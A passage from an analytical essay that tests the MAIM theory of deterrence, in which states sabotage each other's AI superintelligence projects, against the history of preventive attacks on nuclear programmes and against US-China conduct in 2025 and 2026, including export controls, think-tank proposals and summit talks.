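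Waiting for confirmation makes B less likely to act on a false alarm but more likely to miss a real bid. Suppose that B acts only when several independent sources agree, each as reliable as the original detector. Two matching alarms make it 64 per cent likely that the bid is real, which is still slightly too low for B to act. Three raise the likelihood to 88 per cent, but all three sources will detect a real bid only about half the time, and at that rate of detection A races. Real sources are also seldom independent, since a satellite analyst and an electricity analyst may both be reacting to the same new building. An agent inside the laboratory would add far more information than another photograph, provided that the agent reports early enough and the government at home believes the report.

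## Preventive attacks in history

A government that has found a dangerous project and can damage it must still decide to attack. In the example of States A and B, w stood for A's estimate of B's willingness to do so. No state is known to have attacked an AI project to stop it, so the best evidence about w comes from nuclear programmes. Several governments have believed that a rival was about to acquire a weapon that threatened them, and had to decide whether to destroy the programme first.

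### Objections to ordering an attack

Wildeford and Delaney point out that governments regard training an AI model as normal and legitimate, but firing missiles at a datacenter as unacceptable. For MAIM to hold, governments would have to start seeing large training runs as acts of war.

The United Nations Charter allows a state to use force in self-defence against an armed attack, or with the Security Council's approval. Many governments also accept a right to strike first when an attack is imminent. Karl Mueller notes in his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) that pre-emptive war may be legal on these grounds, but that preventive war usually is not. Training a model is not an armed attack, and no treaty forbids it, whereas Iraq, Syria and Iran had all promised not to build nuclear weapons by joining the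 Non-Proliferation Treaty.

An attacker also has to fear retaliation. The 2018 Nuclear Posture Review, which Wildeford and Delaney cite, reserved nuclear weapons for extreme circumstances, which could include "significant non-nuclear strategic attacks" on the American population or infrastructure. Destroying many datacenters and power plants might fit that description, but ruining a training run hardly would. Mueller thinks there is certainly a level below which subtle or limited attacks would carry little or no risk of a nuclear response, although an attacker could not be sure where it is.

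The safest attacks to order are also the least likely to stop a national programme. Mueller expects that a few low-casualty missile strikes would not be enough to cripple the American AI industry. Mazarr writes that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons.

A state that is losing the race might gladly give up its own AI projects to destroy better ones, as Mueller observes. China might therefore sabotage American datacenters even if it expected to lose its own, so the threat of retaliation in kind would not reliably protect the leader. To deter an attack, the leader would have to threaten something more valuable, which would make a wider war more likely.

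In a RAND commentary, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr call the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". They fear that each side would watch the other with near-paranoid intensity and attack too early on poor intelligence. Mazarr quotes their warning of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the commentary mistakes self-defence for aggression. They argue that a state seeking total dominance is the one acting unilaterally and coercively, and that a rival who threatens its project is trying to preserve a balance of power. This is a reasonable moral argument, but the legal one depends on whether the threat is imminent. A project still years from completion is hard to describe as an imminent threat, and one close to completion may already be able to protect itself.

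Some proponents of deterrence by sabotage expect norms to adapt, noting that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930. They also see ambiguity about the red line as an advantage.

Foreign militaries may already see a company's AI training as weapons development, even if the company thinks it is building a product. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) cites research showing that Chinese military writers treated AlphaGo, the Go-playing program built by Google's DeepMind, as an extension of American state power.

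### Two decisions not to attack China

In the early 1960s American leaders expected China, which had fought them in Korea a decade earlier, to build a nuclear bomb soon. The historians William Burr and Jeffrey Richelson used declassified records to reconstruct the debate over how to respond. In 1963 the Joint Chiefs of Staff drew up options that included diplomatic pressure, sabotage, a blockade and air strikes, possibly with a tactical nuclear weapon. That July President Kennedy told his envoy in Moscow, Averell Harriman, to find out whether Khrushchev would act against the Chinese programme or accept American action, but Khrushchev showed no interest.

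Robert Johnson, a State Department planner, argued in 1964 that a Chinese bomb would not change the balance of power enough to justify the risks of an attack. He thought bombing would delay China by a few years at best, and that the United States might not have located every facility. In September President Johnson's senior advisers agreed that they would rather let China test a bomb than launch an unprovoked attack alone. They left open the possibility of striking the facilities if war broke out for some other reason. China tested its first bomb on 16 October.

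American intelligence got important details of China's nuclear programme wrong. In August 1964 analysts judged that a test was unlikely before the end of the year, and they expected a plutonium bomb, whereas China used enriched uranium. The test site was easy to photograph, but the photographs did not show how advanced the work was. An intelligence agency would have similar difficulty judging the progress of an AI project.

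The Soviet Union came closer to attacking China's nuclear installations in 1969, after the two countries' troops fought over an island in the Ussuri river. China had nuclear weapons by then, though few if any could reach Moscow. In August Boris Davydov, a Soviet diplomat in Washington, asked an American official over lunch how the United States would react if the Soviet Union destroyed the installations. The Americans did not encourage the idea. Richard Helms, the director of the CIA, told reporters that the Soviets had been asking other governments similar questions.

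According to Michael Gerson's 2010 CNA study of the 1969 Sino-Soviet border crisis, Chinese leaders did not take Soviet hints of a nuclear attack seriously until CIA director Richard Helms revealed that Moscow had been sounding out foreign reactions to one. They then evacuated senior officials from Beijing, put their forces on alert and, as a concession, agreed to border talks.

The Soviet threat did not stop China's nuclear programme. China gave way on the border, but it tested two devices in late September 1969, while the danger was at its height, and went on building its arsenal. This is the closest historical parallel to MAIM, since one nuclear-armed communist power threatened the weapons programme of another and the target believed the threat. Moscow's reasons for holding back are less clear. It may have feared retaliation with a surviving Chinese warhead, a long land war or the American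 reaction, or it may have been bluffing to get talks.

### Iraq, Syria and Iran

On 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-built reactor near Baghdad, before Iraq could start it up. Iraq could not do much in return, since it was already at war with Iran. But the political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer argues in *Revisiting Osirak* (2011) that the reactor was poorly suited to making a bomb, and that the strike drove Saddam Hussein to begin a secret nuclear weapons programme. Iraq pursued that programme for a decade, until the Gulf War of 1991 and the inspections that followed.

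In 2007 Israel found a reactor in eastern Syria that the United States believed North Korea had helped to build. Prime Minister Ehud Olmert asked President George W. Bush to bomb it. American analysts were highly confident that the building was a reactor but had low confidence that Syria had a weapons programme, because they had found no plant for extracting plutonium. Bush refused, and Israel destroyed the site on 6 September. The two governments drew different conclusions from much the same pictures, partly because a Syrian bomb would have threatened Israel far more than the United States.

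Israel said nothing publicly about the raid until 2018, and Syria denied having lost a reactor. President Bashar al-Assad knew what had happened and could guess who was responsible, but the silence let him avoid retaliating because he had no public humiliation to answer. A state can therefore use an attack to warn a rival privately without forcing it to respond, which makes the early steps of MAIM's escalation ladder more usable than they first appear. This works only if the victim can tell that it was attacked, which may be harder with a disappointing training run than with a bombed building.

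Iran is the most relevant case for MAIM because Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to American action against Iran's nuclear programme. The campaign against the programme began covertly. The Stuxnet attack on the centrifuges at Natanz became public in 2010, and assassins killed at least four Iranian nuclear scientists between 2010 and 2012. Iran went on installing centrifuges. In 2015 it accepted limits on enrichment in return for relief from sanctions, but the United States left that agreement in 2018. After another act of sabotage at Natanz in April 2021, Iran announced that it would enrich uranium to 60 per cent, close to the level needed for weapons.

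Israel began a large air campaign against Iran on 13 June 2025, two days before scheduled American talks with Iran. On 22 June American bombers struck three nuclear sites, including Fordow, which Iran had built under a mountain. In an early assessment that leaked, American intelligence estimated that the strikes had delayed Iran's nuclear programme by a few months, while the Pentagon later said one to two years. Iran stopped cooperating with international inspectors, who could no longer check the whereabouts of about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent. In 2026 American and Israeli forces struck Iran again, and Iran retaliated against targets including Amazon's datacenters in the Gulf.

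The campaign shows that states will sabotage a programme for many years, and will bomb it, if they fear it enough. It also escalated from software attacks to assassination to open war without ending Iran's nuclear potential. The analogy already had two weaknesses when Hendrycks and Khoja wrote in September 2025, before the fighting of 2026. Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, and Israel and the United States were not seeking a stable balance with it.

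### What the cases show about the replies

Norms on preventive attack have changed in the way Hendrycks and Khoja expect, at least among Western governments. In 1981 the Security Council, including the United States, unanimously condemned Israel's raid on Iraq's Osirak reactor. In June 2025, three days after Israel began bombing Iran, the leaders of the G7 group of rich democracies affirmed Israel's right to defend itself, while China and Russia condemned the attacks. But the change took 44 years, and the states attacked had all promised by treaty not to build nuclear weapons. Norms might change faster for AI after a serious accident, though governments have no comparable treaty on which to base the change.

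History gives less support to the claim that ambiguity helps deterrence, because the best example of a red line that worked was precise. At the United Nations General Assembly in September 2012, Israeli Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu drew a red line across a picture of a bomb and said that Iran must not accumulate enough uranium enriched to 20 per cent for a weapon. Analysts put that amount at about 250 kilograms in gas form. Over the following year Iran kept its stock of the gas below that amount by converting some of it into another form.

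Netanyahu's line was easier to monitor than a line for AI would be. It was based on the weight of enriched uranium, which is easy to measure, and inspectors published the figures every few months. Iran also kept making progress without crossing the line, by installing better centrifuges. The episode is still evidence for MAIM, since Iran changed its behaviour, apparently because it feared an attack, and nobody had to carry one out.

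Iran's later experience weakens the lesson. In March 2025 American intelligence agencies judged that Iran was not building a nuclear weapon, and three months later Israel and the United States bombed it. Israel argued that Iran was getting too close to a weapon and that its intentions had changed. Whether or not that was true, other governments saw Iran attacked before it had a nuclear weapon and North Korea, which already had them, left alone. A threat deters only if the target expects to be safer by complying. A builder of superintelligence who concluded from these cases that stopping short was more dangerous would hurry to finish.

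### A statistical study

Political scientists Matthew Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps looked for a general pattern in *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (2010). They compiled the cases between 1941 and 2000 in which one state attacked another's nuclear facilities or considered doing so, and used statistical models to compare them with pairs of states in which neither considered an attack. The period includes the Allied raids on the heavy-water plant at Vemork in Norway, which Germany was using for its nuclear research.

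Fuhrmann and Kreps found that a state was more likely to attack another's nuclear program, or seriously consider it, when the two had fought before, when their foreign policies diverged, and when the state seeking the bomb was highly autocratic. These results held when they accounted for other explanations. They conclude that states act on how threatening a particular owner of the bomb would be. This is why the United States tolerated a British arsenal but debated bombing China's nuclear facilities.

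If AI followed the nuclear pattern, the United States would be more likely to consider attacking a Chinese project than China would be to consider attacking an American one. The two countries fought in Korea and disagree on a great deal, so two of the conditions hold in both directions, but the third holds only when China is the target. For MAIM to restrain the United States, which is in the lead, China has to be strongly willing to attack.

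The study has two limits as evidence about MAIM. It combines actual attacks with cases where leaders only considered one, so it explains why leaders seriously consider an attack better than why they order one. It also covers only the nuclear facilities of states without nuclear weapons, whereas the leading AI powers have them.

### Nuclear-armed targets

No state is publicly known to have attacked a nuclear-armed great power's nuclear weapons programme to stop it. Several episodes come close in some respects.

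| Target | What happened | How it differs from a maiming attack on a great power |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union, 1949–54 | American officers and officials argued for preventive war; Truman and Eisenhower rejected it | No attack |
| China, 1969 | Soviet officials hinted at strikes on nuclear sites | No attack |
| Soviet Union, early 1980s | The CIA passed flawed technology to Soviet buyers and spies | Sabotage of industry and military equipment in general |
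| Israel, 1991 | Iraq fired missiles towards the Dimona reactor and missed | War already under way; Israel is not a great power |
| North Korea, from 2014 | The United States reportedly tried to spoil missile tests with cyber and electronic attacks | Not a great power; effect unproven |
| Russia, 2025 | Ukraine struck strategic bombers with drones smuggled in by lorry | War already under way; existing weapons |

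An American operation against the Soviet Union in the early 1980s is the best precedent for the mildest kind of sabotage. France had obtained a list of Western technology that Soviet spies wanted to steal. Gus Weiss, a White House official who helped design the operation, later wrote in a CIA journal that the agency had arranged for defective versions of this technology to reach the Soviet Union. According to Weiss, flawed chips ended up in military equipment and flawed turbines on a gas pipeline. He was describing his own success, and outsiders cannot easily measure the damage.

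If his account is right, one nuclear superpower covertly sabotaged the other's technology in peacetime and no war followed. This supports the claim that states will sabotage their rivals. The Soviet Union had little standing to complain, because it was stealing the technology. The operation damaged the Soviet Union but did not deter it, because the sabotage worked only while Soviet engineers trusted what they had stolen and so had to come without warning.

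The *New York Times* reported in 2017 that President Obama had ordered the sabotage of North Korean missile tests in 2014. North Korea's missiles failed often in 2016, but the journalists found no proof that sabotage was the cause. By the end of 2017, North Korea had successfully tested a missile that could probably reach the American mainland. Here too, a state was willing to interfere with a nuclear-armed rival's programme so long as the means were covert. The interference did not stop the programme.

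In June 2025, Ukraine attacked airfields deep inside Russia by hiding drones in lorries. James Fearon, in his chapter for Kreps and colleagues, cites the operation as evidence that attackers can get around missile defences. Datacenters deep inside the United States or China are hard to reach with conventional missiles, but the same method could work against their transformers or cooling equipment. Ukraine, however, was fighting for its survival against an invader and had already accepted the worst that Russia was prepared to do.

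The United States had the strongest motive for preventive war before 1949, when it alone had nuclear weapons and expected the Soviet Union to get them. It did not attack, and Truman and Eisenhower each rejected the idea after the first Soviet test. In 1950 Truman publicly disowned preventive war after his navy secretary had spoken in favour of it. The reasons were practical as well as moral. The United States had only about 50 bombs in 1948, and the Soviet army could have overrun much of Western Europe in reply. A country without nuclear weapons can still deter an attack if it can hurt something the attacker values.

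### When nuclear vulnerability became deterrence

Hendrycks and his co-authors compare MAIM to mutual assured destruction, which also began as a vulnerability that neither side had chosen. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949. By the mid-1950s it had some bombers that could reach the United States, and by the early 1960s a small force of intercontinental missiles.

American leaders took time to accept that they were in a nuclear stalemate with the Soviet Union. In September 1963, 14 years after the first Soviet test, a general briefed President Kennedy on a study of nuclear war. In answer to Kennedy's questions, the general said that American losses would be unacceptable even if the United States struck first, and agreed that the two countries had reached a stalemate.

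Agreement between the two governments took longer still. In the mid-1960s Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, began to judge American forces by whether they could be sure of destroying the Soviet Union after absorbing an attack. He also came to think that missile defences would only provoke the other side to build more missiles. He and President Lyndon Johnson put this to the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, at a summit in 1967, but Kosygin rejected it, arguing that weapons that defend people are not the problem.

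Moscow changed its position over the next few years. In May 1972, almost 23 years after the first Soviet nuclear test, Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which limited each country to two missile-defence sites with 100 interceptors each. The two countries cut this to one site each in 1974. The treaty left almost all of both populations exposed, and many strategists read it as proof that the two governments had accepted mutual vulnerability.

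Other scholars doubt that either side ever accepted mutual vulnerability. In *The Revolution that Failed* (2020) Brendan Rittenhouse Green argues that American leaders kept competing for a nuclear advantage through the 1970s. He and Austin Long had earlier shown how much effort the United States put into finding Soviet submarines and mobile missiles, the weapons meant to survive a first strike. In 1983 Ronald Reagan launched a programme to defend the whole country against missiles, and in 2002 the United States withdrew from the ABM Treaty. Mazarr agrees that both sides toyed with ways of escaping mutual destruction, but he thinks senior leaders always recognised that a large nuclear attack would be futile.

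If the sceptics are right, deterrence held for decades between governments that resented their vulnerability and worked to end it. That would lend some support to Hendrycks's theory, because AI deterrence might then work without a treaty and without governments accepting their vulnerability. A leader would only have to believe, when deciding, that an attack was likely.

Nuclear deterrence discouraged states from using their weapons but did very little to stop them from building more. The two superpowers' stockpiles kept growing after 1949, and the world total reached about 70,000 warheads in the 1980s. Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), by contrast, has to stop a state from building something. The ABM Treaty did restrain the building of missile defences, but it was negotiated after both sides had found them expensive and unreliable.

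Mueller adds that countries were vulnerable to nuclear attack more because of physics than because they agreed to be. A few warheads can destroy a country's largest cities, and it is extremely hard to stop them all. No similar physical limit keeps an AI project vulnerable. Its owner can spread chips over more sites, keep copies of the model and hire better guards, so the vulnerability may not last the decade or two that the nuclear powers needed to accept theirs.

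### Preventive attack over advanced AI

In their RAND working paper *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) apply the theory of preventive war to AGI. They consider three scenarios in which the race might lead to an attack and conclude that the probability of war is low in absolute terms. They also find that a state is more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival from gaining one.

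Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, quotes the four variables on which they base this judgement:

1. what kind of shift in power the state expects;
2. how well the possible preventive measures would work;
3. what those measures would cost;
4. whether the state thinks that conflict with the rival is inevitable, which includes expecting the rival to make excessive demands once it is stronger.

These variables fit the nuclear cases fairly well. In 1964 American officials expected a modest shift in power, and they thought bombing China's nuclear program would delay it only briefly and have serious consequences, so they didn't attack. In 1981 Israel expected a large shift and a hostile Iraq, and it could destroy Iraq's reactor in one raid with few consequences. A Chinese leader considering an attack on American AI today would face consequences at least as serious as those of 1964, and would be less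 sure what an attack could achieve. Only a much greater fear of the coming shift in power would outweigh these drawbacks.

Burdette and Demelash think the danger is greatest if leaders believe that AGI will rapidly bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, and that the first country's advantage will last. If AI spreads slowly through economies and armies, a country that is behind has time to catch up and less reason to attack. Clark adds that telling leaders how powerful AI may become could make war more likely. Efforts to convince governments of MAIM's premises could have the same effect.

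Burdette and Demelash's second finding is more damaging to MAIM than their first. MAIM predicts that the country behind will attack the leader before it finishes. They think an attack is relatively more likely to come from a country that already has AGI and wants to keep others from getting it. Such an attack would protect a bid for dominance, so Hendrycks would still have reason to fear it, but a leader who expects to be the attacker has no reason to hold back.

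The low estimate applies to war, and MAIM's milder measures are meant to stop short of war. Another version of the paper, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, repeats that war is improbable but compares the two motives for "preventive attacks". A cyberattack could therefore be much likelier than the low estimate suggests. Operations such as Stuxnet support that view, since they did not lead directly to war.

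Patell and Guest note that writers differ dramatically over how likely preventive conflict is, and they put Hendrycks and his co-authors at the high extreme and Burdette and colleagues at the low extreme. Patell and Guest's own argument helps explain the gap. A government has most reason to attack if it is sure that AI can give a decisive strategic advantage (a lead so large that rivals could no longer resist), that the United States is about to get one, and that Washington would use it to threaten other states' survival. Doubt about any of the three weakens the motive. A government that was 70 per cent confident in each, given the ones before it, would put the chance that all three are true at about 34 per cent.

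Mueller suggests that China might not want to attack at all. It could let the Americans reach AGI first, steal or copy what they had learned, and count on making better use of the technology. Sabotage would interfere with that plan. IAPS adds that influential people in China appear more sceptical than their American counterparts that today's language models will lead to superintelligence.

Japan's 1941 attack on the United States is an awkward precedent for those who expect restraint. Mueller cites it as a case of strategic desperation, in which leaders who expected to lose their position started a disastrous war against a much stronger country. He thinks Chinese leaders facing a decisive defeat in the race to AGI might plausibly feel the same. Japan did not face a nuclear-armed enemy, but its leaders knew they would probably lose a long war.

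Burdette and Demelash recommend making AI infrastructure harder to attack by dispersing and hardening datacenters and building in redundancy. This is nearly the opposite of Hendrycks's advice to avoid drastic hardening. Burdette and Demelash think rivals are unlikely to attack anyway and that resilience would remove what temptation there is, whereas Hendrycks thinks resilience would remove the vulnerability that keeps the leader from making a bid for dominance.

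### How far the record can be trusted

In the example of States A and B, A held back only if there was at least an 83 per cent chance that B would both detect its project and attack. In both 1964 and 1969, a powerful rival had already found China's main nuclear facilities, so only its willingness to attack was in doubt, and it chose not to. If governments in that position attacked 83 per cent of the time, the chance that both would hold back was about 3 per cent. The two decisions are therefore hard to reconcile with a willingness as high as the example requires.

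The same cases are much weaker evidence against moderate chances of attack. Suppose five comparable occasions had all passed without an attack. That would still happen about one time in 20 if the chance of attack were 45 per cent on each occasion. The historical record is therefore consistent with a one-in-three chance that Beijing would sabotage an American intelligence recursion.

The calculation also treats a Chinese atomic bomb and a rival's superintelligence as equal threats. In 1964, American officials decided that they could live with a Chinese bomb because the United States would still be able to destroy China. Hendrycks would say that nobody could make the same decision about a superintelligence that had neutralised the American arsenal. This is a fair objection. Because no government has yet faced such stakes, the historical record cannot refute a prediction about them, but it also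 contains no precedent for it.

The list of cases is also biased in the other direction. It includes the programmes that states attacked or openly debated attacking, but tends to miss any that a government quietly gave up for fear of attack. In 2007 American intelligence agencies judged that Iran had halted its work on designing a weapon in 2003, in response to international pressure. American troops had invaded neighbouring Iraq that spring, partly on the grounds that it was hiding such weapons. Fear of being next may have contributed, and if it did, the threat worked without an attack on Iran. Part of the effect was temporary, though. Iran also agreed in October 2003 to suspend uranium enrichment, the slower and more expensive part of building a weapon, but resumed it in early 2006.

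## How governments have behaved in 2025 and 2026

Abecassis ends his April 2025 essay for MIRI by asking why, if rivals have good reason to stop each other's AI projects, nobody already observes threats or sabotage "beyond export controls". What Washington and Beijing have done since then is the most direct evidence on the claim that MAIM already holds by default.

If the deterrent exists, it should leave at least some of these signs:

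1. A government threatens to attack an AI project that crosses a certain line, or adopts a doctrine that implies such an attack.
2. A government prepares to attack AI projects, for example by planting malicious software in the networks that serve them.
3. A government sabotages a rival's project.
4. A leader slows or abandons a project and attributes the decision to fear of sabotage.

Armed forces and intelligence agencies hide their preparations, and competent saboteurs hide their work, so outsiders learn little from finding no sign of either. The absence of public threats is more informative, because a threat works only if the target hears it. Governments can make threats privately, but the hints that Soviet diplomats gave in 1969 soon reached the press.

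### Official threats and doctrine

The Trump administration set out its AI policy in *America's AI Action Plan* in July 2025. In its opening pages, Trump calls it a national security imperative to achieve "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". The plan tells agencies to collect intelligence on foreign frontier AI projects, enforce chip export controls more strictly, and build government datacenters that can withstand attacks by the most capable states. It does not threaten to attack any foreign project.

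In November 2025 Trump signed an order creating the Genesis Mission, under which the Department of Energy is building an AI platform to speed up scientific research. He compared the effort to the Manhattan Project in urgency and ambition. The order does not mention a plan to build superintelligence. But Hendrycks had argued eight months earlier that rivals would sabotage an AI Manhattan Project, and an administration that feared such sabotage would probably have avoided the comparison.

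American policy on protecting AI companies is also unclear. *Data Is Now the Front Line of Warfare*, published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, calls for the government to declare that it will treat an attack on the assets of critical American companies as an attack on the United States. The proposal would be unnecessary if the government had already declared this. The article also reports complaints from companies that the intelligence they receive from the government is thin, inconsistent or late. This is a problem for MAIM too, because private companies build the AI systems. If Beijing warned Washington privately, the developer of the threatened project might never hear of it, and only the government could then restrain the project.

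Chinese officials have objected to an AI monopoly without saying what they would do about one. In July 2026 Xi Jinping told the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai that AI development should not be "a solo performance by a single country", according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026). He did not name the United States. He also offered developing countries help with open-source AI.

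China's disarmament ambassador, Shen Jian, told a United Nations meeting in June 2026 that military AI could affect strategic stability and raise the risk of miscalculation. According to the Straits Times article that reported his remarks, *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*, the Chinese Foreign Ministry's arms control department is formally responsible for AI as well as nuclear weapons and missiles. Beijing therefore has officials who could tell Washington where its red line lies. Shen was concerned with weapons, which he said should stay under human control.

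Neither government appears to have said publicly that it would attack a rival for pursuing some AI capability or method of research.

### A proposal to plan for attacks on China

The most explicit American discussion of maiming attacks in 2026 came from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank that has long advised the American government on defence. Jacob Stokes, a former White House official, published its *Superpowers and AGI* on 27 August. He assumes, rather than predicts, that AGI is close or already exists, and works through four phases: both countries are pursuing it, one is on the verge of it, only one has it, and both have it.

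He discusses using infiltration or cyberattacks to sabotage the other state if it is ahead. TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI* quotes his view that cyberattacks "might not provoke large-scale retaliation". Missiles and bombs are his final option, and he calls them the most dangerous. *Superintelligence Strategy* has a similar escalation ladder and also prefers covert means.

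Stokes's recommendations suggest that the government has not yet prepared for any of it. He wants policymakers to rehearse deciding whether, when and how to block a Chinese AGI project, and to build a technically sophisticated system for tracking inputs to AGI and the performance of frontier systems. At an online event on 3 September he said that the Pentagon, the National Security Agency and others should start assessing what intelligence they would need to justify such action. Huaqiao's *"Extremely Reckless"* (2026), a Chinese-language article that draws on the *South China Morning Post*, reports these remarks and his admission that for decades American agencies have not organised themselves to obtain technical secrets by espionage. Secret plans may exist that Stokes does not know about, but he is a former official who follows the subject closely, and an effective deterrent would already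 have required the work he is asking for.

Stokes also advises the United States to prepare to reverse engineer or steal AGI technology if China gets it first. That would weaken the American motive for an attack, much as Mueller suggested about China. Stokes adds that AGI would not automatically bring dominance, because a country might fail to turn it into wealth and power at a reasonable cost.

The proposal drew objections in both countries. William Hartung, an arms analyst at the Project On Government Oversight, a Washington watchdog group, told the *South China Morning Post* that attacking datacenters over how China might use them would be extremely reckless and risk a shooting war between two nuclear powers.

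In *Military strikes on China's data centers*, the Chinese state newspaper Global Times called the idea a "dangerous delusion". It said that talk of using force against civilian infrastructure was indistinguishable from terrorism, and noted that some ideas from CNAS, a US think tank, might later become official policy. It added that China and the United States are both nuclear powers and that what an attack would mean "needs no elaboration".

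That remark is a deterrent threat meant to protect datacenters. The editorial writers pointed to China's nuclear weapons to discourage an attack on its AI industry. They did not suggest that China might attack American datacenters for the same reasons, or that fear of an American attack would lead China to build less. An editorial is not government policy, but this one responds to a direct American discussion of maiming attacks, and its writers condemn the idea. If Beijing privately relied on threatening the United States with such attacks, its newspapers would be making that threat harder to defend.

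### Chinese writing on the rivalry

MAIM rarely appears in the Chinese writing closest to policy. Chinese strategists warn mainly of accidents, misunderstanding and an uncontrolled technology race, and they usually recommend talks.

Xiao Qian is deputy director of the Center for International Security and Strategy at Tsinghua University, which has run an unofficial dialogue on AI with the Brookings Institution since 2019. In *China and the United States Should Jointly Advance AI Safety*, first published in *Foreign Policy*, Xiao Qian (2026) calls continued dialogue a strategic necessity. She sees its purpose as managing shared risks, building technical confidence and keeping competition from causing a crisis, and does not expect it to end the rivalry.

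Xiao also sees a change in how Chinese developers talk. Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek and Tang Jie, a co-founder of Zhipu AI, have spoken publicly about AGI and stressed safety testing and responsible deployment. If Chinese officials come to share their expectations about AGI, Beijing will have more reason to fear an American breakthrough. CNAS found in August that AGI was moving up Beijing's AI priorities, but that it did not guide China's AI community as it does Silicon Valley's, and might never do so.

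Chinese scholars are aware of the rivalry. In an earlier essay, *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, Xiao cites Washington's emphasis on "winning the AI race" as one source of suspicion between the two countries. In *From Technology to Power*, Cai Cuihong and Wang Yibo (2026) describe how the logic of American AI strategy has changed under Trump. They cite other Chinese research that finds the strategy more confrontational and less focused on governance.

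Tsinghua's centre also published a collection, Xiao, Sun and colleagues' *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (2026), with essays on cooperation over AI safety, the two countries' different paths to AGI, military uses of AI and disinformation. Scholars preparing for talks would probably cover these subjects.

Published essays are weak evidence of what the Chinese military thinks. Scholars at a leading university have reasons to sound conciliatory, especially before a summit, and officers who planned attacks on datacenters would not publish the plans. But if Chinese strategists wanted Americans to believe that an intelligence recursion would provoke sabotage, they could easily and deniably say so in these journals and dialogues.

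### Preparations and sabotage

China has prepared to damage American infrastructure that AI companies use. In February 2024, American agencies said that hackers working for the Chinese state had entered the networks of energy, water, transport and communications companies so that they could disrupt them in a crisis. China could use that access to cut power to a datacenter, which supports the claim of mutual vulnerability.

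The evidence about China's purpose concerns Taiwan rather than AI. *The Wall Street Journal* reported in April 2025 that Chinese officials had referred indirectly to these intrusions at a meeting in Geneva in December 2024, and that the Americans present took the remarks as a tacit admission and a warning about Taiwan. If that account is right, Beijing has already used the threat of sabotage for deterrence, by preparing the access, letting Washington find out, and linking it to something it wanted Washington not to do. Nobody has reported a similar hint about AI research.

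No government is publicly known to have damaged a rival's AI project to stop it. Iran attacked Amazon's datacenters in retaliation during a war that had already begun (The Intercept, 2026). The known espionage cases involve theft, and a thief benefits when the victim's project does well.

The public record is consistent with a small amount of successful sabotage, since covert tampering might have escaped notice and a company that recognised it might keep quiet. But undetected attacks would not by themselves restrain anyone, because a company that has noticed nothing has no new reason to stop.

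### Export controls as a mild form of maiming

Abecassis makes an exception for export controls, with some reason. The United States has restricted China's access to advanced AI chips since October 2022, partly to slow its progress in military AI. The controls reduce the computing power available to Chinese developers, which would also be a saboteur's aim, and Washington can tighten them in small steps without using force.

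The Commerce Department announced its latest export restrictions on 16 November 2026, three days before Trump met Xi in Shenzhen. It said it would require licences to ship advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, to stop Chinese firms from using them in datacenters there. It exempted companies with headquarters in the United States. China's commerce ministry said it was strongly dissatisfied and warned of countermeasures, according to Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*.

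Export controls are nevertheless not a deterrent of the kind MAIM describes, because they do not depend on what China does. A deterrent penalty has a red line, and the target can avoid the penalty by not crossing it. A Chinese developer cannot get unrestricted chips by promising not to attempt a recursion. The controls restrict ordinary commercial AI as much as anything dangerous, and they have been in force for four years whatever China did. Washington is also using them to preserve its own lead, whereas the threat in MAIM is supposed to keep any country from pulling too far ahead.

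In applying its export controls, Washington has treated advanced chips as a bargaining counter, which suggests that it does not see a Chinese superintelligence as an imminent threat to its survival. In December 2025 Trump said he would allow Nvidia to sell its H200, a powerful chip but not its best, to approved Chinese customers in return for a 25 per cent share of the sales. Head Topics reports that he told Fox News in November 2026 that the United States might sell China Nvidia's Blackwell chips in two or three years, when they were no longer the most advanced. He had also put off tougher limits, according to American media reports, and told reporters that it was unwise to insult China just before a visit. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was meanwhile frustrated by delays in restricting other Nvidia chips.

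The chip dispute does contain one good example of mutual deterrence. In October 2025 China announced much wider controls on rare earths, metals that chip factories and many other industries need. After Trump and Xi met at the end of that month, Beijing suspended most of the new controls for a year, and Washington suspended a recent rule extending its export restrictions to the subsidiaries of blacklisted Chinese firms. Each government had a threat that the other believed. The two sides later extended their trade truce to 10 January 2027.

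The bargain did not cover AI development, but it shows what successful coercion between these two governments looks like. Each announced what it would restrict, the other side's industries complained, and the leaders then made a deal. A threat against AI projects need not follow the same course, since it would be more dangerous to announce, but it would still have to change what the other side does.

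### The summits and the AI dialogue

Trump and Xi discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026 and agreed to begin official talks. The two governments had last held formal talks on AI in May 2024, under President Biden.

At their September meeting in Washington, the United States and China agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next exchange due by November, and to set up a channel for reporting incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) compares the two official texts, in which the White House calls the forum the "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and China's State Council calls it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The American title is not evidence of MAIM, because "super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general and the talks were not about systems vastly better than humans.

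Trump refused to slow American AI development, saying around the time of the summit that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). In November he told Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) leaders, at a meeting that Xi chaired, that the United States was the world leader in superintelligence and opposed "anything to control or stifle SI". He conceded that the technology had "some bad elements" that needed careful management.

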